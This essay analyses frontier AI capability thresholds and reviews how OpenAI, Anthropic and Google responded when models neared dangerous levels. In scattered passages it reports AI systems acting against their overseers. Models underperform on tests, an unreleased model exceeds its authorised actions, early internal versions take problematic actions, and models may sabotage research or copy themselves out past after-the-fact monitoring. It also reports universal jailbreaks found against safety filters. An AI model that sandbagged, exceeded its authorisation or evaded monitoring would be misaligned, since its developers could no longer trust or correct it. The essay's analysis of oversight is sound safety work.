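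Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80, scores have been rising by five points a month, and the company tests every three months. Scores could rise by 15 points between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 65. If progress then doubles to ten points a month, a model that has just scored 65 reaches the critical level after six weeks, halfway to the next test. Alert thresholds therefore depend on a forecast of progress, and the company has to lower them or test more often when progress speeds up.

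After an alert, Google DeepMind must assess how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. If a model has reached the level, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and one of its own governance bodies must approve the safety case before general release. For models that can accelerate AI research, large-scale internal use also requires a safety case. The policy also recommends security levels for the model weights, and this security matters as soon as the weights exist.

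### Obligations before release

All three companies now attach some duties to models that the public can't use. Otherwise a developer could avoid the safeguards by keeping its best model to itself, which is a realistic possibility for models that help with AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether companies would release such models. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. Many of them thought such a model would be worth more as a research tool than as a product, and that selling it would help competitors.

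By November 2026, OpenAI had divided a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and required a safety review before each move between stages. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it.

These internal duties come largely from the companies' own policies. OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. Calvin complains that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. A company can therefore change many of the rules for unreleased models without changing what it has promised regulators.

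### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

An ordinary threshold rule requires safeguards once the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. A "cannot rule out" rule requires them unless the evidence shows that the model has not crossed it, so uncertainty alone is enough to trigger them.

OpenAI has moved towards the second rule in practice. In December 2025, the company was planning as though any new model could be High (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). In August 2026, it applied its strictest security requirements to Astra because the model "may" have had Critical abilities. OpenAI's policy is less demanding, and tells staff to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

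The case for acting on uncertainty depends on how often tests are wrong. Suppose a developer thinks, from the performance of earlier models, that a new model has a 20% chance of being over a threshold. Its test catches 80% of the models that are over and wrongly flags 10% of those that aren't. If 1,000 models were in this position, the results would look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

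| | Positive test | Negative test | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Under the threshold | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Share over the threshold | 67% | 5% | 20% |

A positive result raises the chance that the model is over the threshold from 20% to about 67%. A negative result lowers it only to about 5%, because 40 of the 760 models that pass are over the threshold. A developer that accepts at most a 1% chance of leaving such a model unprotected has to apply the safeguards whatever the result.

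If p is the chance before the test, s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f is its false alarm rate, then the chance after a negative result is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With the other numbers unchanged, a negative result brings the chance that a model is over the threshold below 1% only if the test catches more than about 96% of the models that are over it. The developer could instead keep the same test and use it only on models whose chance of being over the threshold was below about 4% before testing.

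Repeating the test can also help. If the tests made their mistakes independently, a second negative result would lower the chance to about 1.2%, and a third to about 0.3%. But the mistakes often won't be independent. If all three tests miss an ability because nobody has found the right way to prompt the model, the second and third results add very little information.

Whether 1% is a sensible tolerance depends on how much damage the model could do and how much the safeguards cost. Suppose that a model over the threshold would cause $10 billion of expected damage without safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. The safeguards are then worth up to $500 million if there is a 5% chance that the model is over the threshold, and up to $100 million if the chance is 1%. A company with cheap safeguards and a potentially catastrophic model should therefore act on small probabilities.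 OpenAI's framework doesn't give a percentage, but "cannot rule out" can't literally mean a tolerance of zero, because then no test could ever clear a model.

Acting on small probabilities leads to more unnecessary safeguards. In the example, safeguarding only the models that test positive covers 240 models, 80 of them unnecessarily, and leaves 40 dangerous models without safeguards. The 1% rule covers every dangerous model, but also all 800 models that don't need safeguards.

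The two rules also give developers opposite incentives. If only a positive result triggers safeguards, a developer that wants to avoid them benefits from a weak test. If safeguards apply by default, the same developer has a reason to invest in a test good enough to rule out the capability. I think this is a considerable advantage of the "cannot rule out" rule, though it depends on somebody checking that the test is as sensitive as the developer claims.

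### The specification problem

Better tests don't help much if the threshold itself is in the wrong place. Field and colleagues report that, according to several researchers, the more precisely someone defines a threshold, the further it moves from the risk that motivated it (the specification problem).

For the study, the team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The interviews were about AI that automates AI research, which 20 of the 25 named as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They also covered "red lines", which the team defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

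OpenAI gives two ways to meet its Critical threshold for self-improvement. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is close to the feared danger but hard to measure. The other is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months. This is easy to measure, but a human discovery that made training faster could trigger it, and a chip shortage could prevent a very capable AI researcher from triggering it. If the company needs three months to confirm the faster pace, it will also have gone through about three more generations of models by the time it confirms that the threshold has been met.

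In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that it may soon reach its own threshold for AI-driven progress, although it had not found that any current model exceeded it. The company also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

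Other precise measures have the same weakness. Some of the interviewed researchers wanted to track the length of task an AI system can complete alone, and one mentioned 40 hours as a milestone. A 40-hour threshold would be clear, but whether a system reached it would depend on which tasks the testers chose. Perplexity, which OpenAI wants to use for shared industry thresholds, is easier to calculate but isn't tied to any particular harm. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

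The gap between the test and the feared harm is probably smaller in cybersecurity. Testers can ask a model to break into a real, well-defended browser in an isolated environment, which is almost the same act as the one they fear. Biology tests have to use safer substitutes. For self-improvement, researchers don't agree on what the dangerous event would look like.

The researchers were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw practical difficulties. One former employee of a frontier company called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is at least transparent. Some opponents thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. One researcher at a frontier company expected any threshold set now to look silly later. AI might reach it without much happening, in which case a ban would have prevented useful progress. Another participant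 pointed out that a line set too early blocks beneficial work, while one set too late is useless.

Almost all the researchers favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred this to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. Reporting partly avoids the specification problem, because a regulator can look at several imperfect measures without deciding in advance which one matters. But it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the reports.

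I would not put much weight on the exact balance of opinion. The sample was small and not random, one person developed the coding categories, and the team used an AI model to sort the participants' positions. Red lines in the study also imply a stronger response than many company thresholds do. The argument about specification is more useful than the balance of opinion because anyone can check it against actual thresholds.

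OpenAI combines a broad verbal threshold with exact test scores, which is a reasonable compromise. The verbal definition keeps the threshold tied to the danger, and staff use the scores to decide when to look more carefully. Someone, at present usually an employee of the developer, then has to judge whether a given set of scores meets that definition.

### When the developer runs the test

A developer that finds its own model dangerous may have to delay it, restrict it or spend more on security. This gives the developer a reason to test less thoroughly and to interpret unclear results favourably, even if nobody sets out to deceive.

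Test results depend on how much effort testers put in, because a model doesn't display all its abilities by default. Testers have to draw them out, a process called elicitation. They might try better prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer, or train a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's policy requires tests at the most capable settings, on a version that almost never refuses and with the best available tools. It also treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because users may find better methods after release. A model may also underperform on a test without being told to, so developers can't assume a low score reflects its full ability.

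Suppose weak elicitation reduces the share of dangerous models caught in the earlier example from 80% to 50%. The number of positive results falls from 240 to 180, and the 60 models no longer caught are all over the threshold. The chance that a model is dangerous after a negative result is then about 12%, but anyone who still believes the test catches 80% will think it is 5%. Outsiders can't see this difference from the published score alone, so they also need to know how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

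Ambiguous results give the developer more discretion. If a model scores above the preset level, staff can argue that it had memorised the answers or that the test was too easy. If it scores just below, they can call the matter settled. These arguments are sometimes correct, so a company can't forbid them, but it can commit in advance to how it will respond to each doubt. OpenAI resolved one such doubt about Astra by running a newer cyber test instead of dismissing the suspect score.

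Companies can have reasons to overstate what a model can do as well as to understate it. A company that needs investors may gain from a model that sounds frighteningly powerful, and some of the more sceptical researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that frontier companies tend to exaggerate. A company could also want to appear careful. These motives may partly offset the wish to avoid safeguards, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel it out exactly.

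Outside testers can reduce the problem because they don't pay for the safeguards that a positive result would trigger. They may also try methods that the company's staff overlooked. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, the company arranges independent tests if it decides that a model needs deeper study and if suitable testers are available.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind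 it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

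Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Access matters because assessors who see only the records a company selects may judge those records correctly and still miss a problem.

Outside reviewers can also accept a conclusion while questioning the reasoning behind it. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methods of Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's August report also includes a review that Claude, the company's own model, wrote of one of its risk assessments. This review may catch errors, but it is hardly independent, since Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment concerns the danger from Anthropic's models.

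None of these arrangements gives an outsider the power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. If Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitoring would miss a model's attempts to subvert it, OpenAI's leaders will still decide whether to add safeguards or stop using the model. They will decide knowing that Apollo's report will become public.

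## What developers did when a capability threshold was reached

OpenAI and Anthropic have described in some detail how they handled five models that seemed close to a dangerous level of ability. For four of them, a capability threshold led to new safeguards. Anthropic held back the fifth, Claude Mythos Preview, for reasons outside its formal thresholds. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that made the decisions, so it is much better evidence of what they did than of what they would have done without a threshold.

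### Biological weapons

Anthropic began preparing before it had a model that clearly needed stronger safeguards. Its policy at the time required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. It also required them if Anthropic had not established that a model was far enough below that level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after this launch it decided to protect its next most advanced model at ASL-3, even if tests had not shown this was necessary.

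Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

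The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, automatic filters that scan requests and answers in real time and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many requests, and aimed to fix any they found within days or weeks. It used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from taking the weights. According to Anthropic, one of these limits how fast data can leave the machines where the weights are stored. For example, if the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them.

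Precautions that a company adopts because of uncertainty can last as long as the uncertainty does. Anthropic said it might remove Opus 4's protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Almost a year later, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the equivalent threshold, and it kept protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

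OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. It was already running early versions of the safeguards on models below that level, such as o3, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It used this period to improve the filters and fix problems in how staff reviewed flagged conversations.

On 17 July, 29 days after the announcement, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked the model ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average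 of 1.5 for o3. It did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Seven experts who tried a version without refusals thought it could help graduate students and researchers a great deal, but it also made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI acted because its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model over it. The safeguards drew on more than a year of work. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons, ran two layers of filters on all of the model's traffic, and banned users who tried to misuse it. It also guarded against the model helping experts with known biological threats, although the High threshold covers only help to novices.

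OpenAI made the same precautionary designation for GPT-5 the following month. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, recommends this approach to other developers.

### Cyberattack

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice.

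OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, each with a preset passing level. A model has to pass all three before OpenAI will consider it High, but passing them doesn't prove that it is. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles, and scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench, which tests finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

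OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because its attacks weren't consistent enough, and OpenAI associates consistency with the CVE-Bench test. The company ran 34 challenges three times each, so the rise from 87% to 90% is only about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance. The improvement on whole networks was more substantial, but outside tests were less alarming. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges that tested planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In two of Irregular's three other groups of challenges, the older GPT-5.2-Thinking did better, although Irregular ran it with different supporting software. OpenAI could have made many arguments against the High designation if it had wanted to avoid it.

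OpenAI's safeguards took months to build. They detect risky requests, send some to a less capable fallback model, and invite users with legitimate reasons to apply for trusted access. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the main filter and found six that worked on every test prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find one that succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the six jailbreaks, because of their nature and because other defences remained, and said it would fix them.

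The precaution OpenAI announced for Astra on 7 August 2026 became a firm Critical designation on 1 September. GPT-5.3-Codex had become the company's first High model in cybersecurity just under seven months earlier.

OpenAI released the model two days after the designation. To work out how much, if any, of the 27 days between the first announcement and the release was a delay, outsiders would need to know the release date OpenAI had planned before it saw the test results.

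### Restrictions with other possible causes

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model could autonomously find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, to use only for cybersecurity. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, this was the first time since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld a model from the public entirely.

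Anthropic states in a footnote that this decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though it could easily be mistaken for the strongest response to a threshold so far. Under that policy, the company concluded that the model was below its thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research, although it was less confident about automated research than for any earlier model. It judged overall catastrophic risk to be low.

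Anthropic's formal triggers therefore did not require the most severe restriction it has placed on a release. To its credit, the company noticed a danger and acted on it anyway, but outsiders could not have predicted the restriction from the policy or held Anthropic to it.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had dropped a planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's thresholds are based on a model's abilities, so they don't cover this kind of behaviour.

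A threshold could still have contributed indirectly. If GPT-6.1 Astra is at least as good at cyberattack as Astra, it also counts as Critical, and OpenAI has to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. That would be difficult to show for a model that keeps going beyond its instructions. The best evidence of whether the threshold contributed would be OpenAI's own assessment of the safeguards, or a less capable model that behaved the same way and still went on sale.

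Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, according to 9to5Google. The restriction shouldn't count as a response to a threshold unless Google links it to a critical capability level. Google DeepMind's framework requires an approved safety case before the general release of a model that has reached such a level, which could explain a limited launch. But companies also start with a few customers when they are short of computing capacity or want feedback.

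### Acting early and without proof

The table sets out the timing of the five well-documented cases.

| Model | Conclusion about the threshold | Before release | Release | Access to the most sensitive abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Need for ASL-3 not ruled out | Preparation began after the previous model's launch | May 2025 | Vetted organisations, exempt from some filters |
| ChatGPT agent | High in biology, as a precaution | Public warning 29 days earlier | 17 July 2025 | Vetted customers, under a planned scheme |
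| GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Months of work on safeguards | 5 February 2026 | Logged-in users, with identity checks for frequent high-risk use |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restriction not required by a threshold | 42 days of internal use | 7 April 2026, partners only | Selected partners |
| Astra | Critical, first as a possibility and then as a finding | 27 days from first announcement | 3 September 2026 | A small group of testers |

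For Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, the company announced the designation on launch day, with the safeguards already running. Karnofsky hoped if-then commitments would work this way. The timing also makes the designations hard to interpret, because a company without finished safeguards could have read the same ambiguous results as showing that the model was below the threshold. There is no evidence that either company did this, and OpenAI's reading of the mixed results for GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that it did not. Astra is the only one of these models for which the company announced a possible crossing while it was still strengthening the safeguards.

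Early preparation worked best where models approached the threshold gradually. OpenAI had more than a year to prepare in biology, and Anthropic could see the trend in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both companies were less prepared for the larger jumps in cyber ability in 2026. OpenAI had not specified its safeguards for a Critical model in advance, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview while it developed the safeguards needed for a general release.

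Companies can also accept a precautionary designation more easily when it costs them little. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 filters to affect only a narrow range of requests and to add moderate computing costs. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.3-Codex to programmers. Neither company had to give up a product, so these cases are weak evidence of what either would do if the precaution cost it most of a model's revenue.

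### One model in two versions

Developers have limited what they lose by crossing a threshold, partly by releasing the same model in a restricted and a full version. In the clearest example, Anthropic released a new and more capable model in June 2026, about nine weeks after it had withheld Mythos Preview. It released the model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5.

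OpenAI restricted access more tightly as its models became more dangerous, which is what a sensible system of thresholds should produce. It gave logged-in users of GPT-5.3-Codex the advanced cyber abilities by default, and required identity checks only from those who often used them for high-risk work. With Astra, it limited the most advanced functions to selected testers from the start.

A split release puts less revenue at risk than withholding the model, so the developer has less reason to dispute an ambiguous test result. If 3% of a model's revenue came from high-risk uses, blocking those uses for everyone would cost the developer at most about 3% of that revenue, while withholding the model would cost all of it. Defenders also get the full abilities early, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model.

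The disadvantage of a split release is that the public version still has the dangerous ability, behind a filter. Someone who gets past the filters on Fable 5 has something close to Mythos 5. Nobody outside the partner organisations could try this with Mythos Preview, because it had no public version. Trusted access adds another risk, since an attacker may pass the identity check. OpenAI accepts both risks for GPT-5.3-Codex, and adds that an attacker might divide a campaign into small steps that each look harmless. The filters also block some legitimate work, which shifts part of the burden from the developer to its users.

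### Use inside the company

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the partners did. The company was worried enough to review the model's behaviour for 24 hours before widespread internal use, seeking assurance that it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic had not done this for any earlier model. The model passed, but Anthropic later reported that early internal versions had taken problematic actions. It also reported problems in its own safety processes that it found only after staff had started using the model.

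A rule that applies on release, such as California's reporting duty, would not have covered those six weeks. Anthropic's separate risk report on Mythos Preview deals with the danger that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. This danger can arise without any release.

GPT-5.3-Codex exposed a weakness in OpenAI's rule for internal use. The company recognised that strong cyber skills could help a model sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems, if it were inclined to. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against this before any model rated High in cybersecurity went into large-scale internal use. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the requirement only for models that could also work autonomously for long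 periods.

OpenAI did not yet have a robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its internal monitoring examined the model's activity afterwards, so it could reveal misbehaviour but not prevent it. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal Safeguards Report on internal risks, but said it had seen no evidence that the model was inclined to misbehave or had the necessary autonomy. The company may well have always intended the narrower rule, but it announced this reading when the first model had reached the threshold, and it made the duty depend on long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well. Six months later, the company was much stricter with Astra, restricting internal work on suspicion alone.

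These cases show that developers are paying more attention to internal use, but they are weaker evidence that developers are withholding their best models from the public. Only staff and partners could use Mythos Preview. The other four models were all released to the public, although sometimes with their most sensitive abilities blocked. Measuring a real shift would require knowing when staff first used each model, and companies do not routinely publish those dates.

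### Forced preparation or terms of release

Thresholds may have made companies build safeguards that they would otherwise have built later or not at all. Anthropic gave its policy as the reason for preparing ASL-3, and prepared it before any model had definitely crossed the threshold. OpenAI's case for releasing ChatGPT agent depended on safeguards, because the company could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous abilities.

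On a more sceptical reading, thresholds only set the terms on which companies release their models, because none has stopped a release for long. This accurately describes the four models that went on public sale. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, but about nine weeks later a public model had those abilities, behind filters. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex knowing that there were universal jailbreaks against its main filter.

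The lack of long delays doesn't count much against the first reading, however. OpenAI's biological safeguards drew on more than a year of work. If the company had started that work only after seeing ChatGPT agent's test results, and had waited for the safeguards, the release would have been about a year late. A threshold that prompted the work a year in advance would have improved safety greatly without visibly delaying the release.

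Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview allows a rough comparison between biology and cybersecurity. Its policy had a threshold and required protections for biology, and the company already had strong filters it could apply to the new model. The policy did not require the restriction for cybersecurity, and the company still needed to develop safeguards suitable for the public. This fits the idea that thresholds lead to preparation, but there are other explanations. The model's cyber ability had improved suddenly, and cyber defence and attack use many of the same techniques, which probably makes good filters harder to build.

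Companies also have other reasons to build safeguards. Customers, insurers and governments might demand them, and no company wants its product associated with a biological attack. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though its own thresholds didn't require it to. Thresholds therefore probably led companies to build some safeguards sooner, but there is less evidence that those safeguards would not otherwise exist.

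Internal records could show which of the two readings is right. If a company's spending on biological safeguards rose soon after it adopted a biological threshold, while its spending on comparable dangers without a threshold did not, the threshold probably caused the increase. Launch plans written before the tests would show whether a designation delayed a release, and by how much.

A failed safeguard would be an even better test of whether a threshold has real force. Suppose a company sets a standard for its filters in advance, and the filters fall short a week before a planned launch, when a rival is about to release a similar model. Postponing the launch until the filters meet the standard would show that the threshold constrains the company. If the company instead lowered the standard or decided that the failure didn't matter, the threshold would have affected little more than the terms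 of release.

Better capability tests would also provide evidence of whether a threshold led a company to add safeguards. Anthropic reserved the right to drop the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. If a company removes its safeguards as soon as a model is clearly below the threshold, the threshold was probably the main reason for having them. A company that keeps them probably has other reasons, and might have built them without a threshold.

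## How thresholds affect competition between developers and between states

A developer that pauses at a threshold bears the losses from pausing. A rival that continues can take its customers and may still cause the disaster the pause was meant to prevent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by making some of their commitments depend on what other developers do.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

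Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if a model needed the ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic had not yet met it, the company had to stop training any model that was at least as capable. But a footnote allowed that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, quotes the same footnote.

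OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

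A company has clear reasons to want such a clause. Suppose a rival sells an unfiltered model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon. Attackers blocked by Anthropic's filters can switch to that model, so the filters prevent few attacks. They still cost money and annoy legitimate users, some of whom will also switch. Anthropic relies on this reasoning in its footnote when it describes the extra risk from its own models as small.

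The reasoning is weaker for other dangers, such as an AI system sabotaging its developer's work or escaping the developer's control. A careless rival doesn't make such a system any safer, because each badly monitored system adds its own chance of disaster.

Even for misuse, small contributions to risk add up if every developer has a clause. Suppose one careless release creates a 2% annual chance of catastrophe, and each of four other developers would add 0.3 percentage points by relaxing its own safeguards. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together the four raise the annual risk to 3.2%.

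OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but that minimum falls with the rival's standard. If we could score safeguards out of ten and the rival scored three, OpenAI could go from eight to four. Another developer with the same clause could then point to OpenAI's four to justify weakening its own safeguards. The condition about overall risk should prevent most of this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained more generally that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", because it was vague about the level of assurance OpenAI needs. That vagueness also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether OpenAI's safeguards are still more protective than a rival's.

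A clause of this kind could also discourage careless releases, because a developer that expects its rivals to relax their safeguards in response knows its advantage won't last. But the developer has to believe the threat, and both companies said only that they "might" or "may" act. It also has to care about the extra danger, and a company far behind the leaders may be happy to see everyone's standards fall.

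### The dropped pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Total risk depends on all developers, so if one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

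Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises a delay only in certain circumstances involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
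|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, now or soon, has it under control | Match or exceed the rivals' protections, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
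| A rival is close, and its protections are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The commitments leave out the case in the last row, which may well be the most common. Anthropic is released from the duty if even one close rival is too secretive for it to get strong evidence about that rival's protections. Suppose Anthropic has five close rivals and an 80% chance of getting this evidence about each one. If these chances are independent, it has only a 33% chance of getting the evidence for all five.

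Under these policies, a developer adds safeguards when it can't rule out a dangerous capability in its own model. Uncertainty about rivals has the opposite effect, because Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply when it can't tell whether they are careful. Anthropic's old policy required it to pause unless it invoked the exception and publicly acknowledged the risk.

Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for dropping the pledge, among other things, and his criticism is reasonable. Anthropic gave up a burdensome promise before any rival had forced it to, and its rivals now have less reason to expect restraint from it. In Anthropic's defence, a promise it expected to break would have had little value, and the footnote had already weakened the pledge.

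The new policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to quietly use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' systems pose risks anyway, its Risk Report must compare its models and protections with its competitors' and describe what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the company consults on policy, must both approve the report if this argument plays a major role. They can still choose to delay a model, but the policy doesn't require them to.

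The commitment in the second row gives careful rivals a reason to prove that they are careful, because if they all do, Anthropic has to match them or wait. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In that version, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research, which in the February version used the same test as the definition of "highly capable".

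### When rivals would slow down together

Anthropic's argument assumes that rivals would keep going if it stopped. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

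The model has two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between zero (a pause) and one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety level, which could represent the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. While the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level, there is no danger. While it is above, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard can grow as the gap widens, and it continues during a pause because the AI systems already built still exist.

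The safety level that Fudenberg and Koh call a threshold differs from the threshold triggers in laws and company policies. It moves as safety improves, and a firm that reaches it has no obligation to stop and does so only if stopping is more profitable.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both race, their profits therefore grow at α − β. If both pace, which means advancing at speed g and staying level with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no hazard. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and suppose for simplicity that the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is above safety. For two firms that start level with each other and with safety, each unit of current profit is worth

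1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race, and

1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1. When the hazard varies with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

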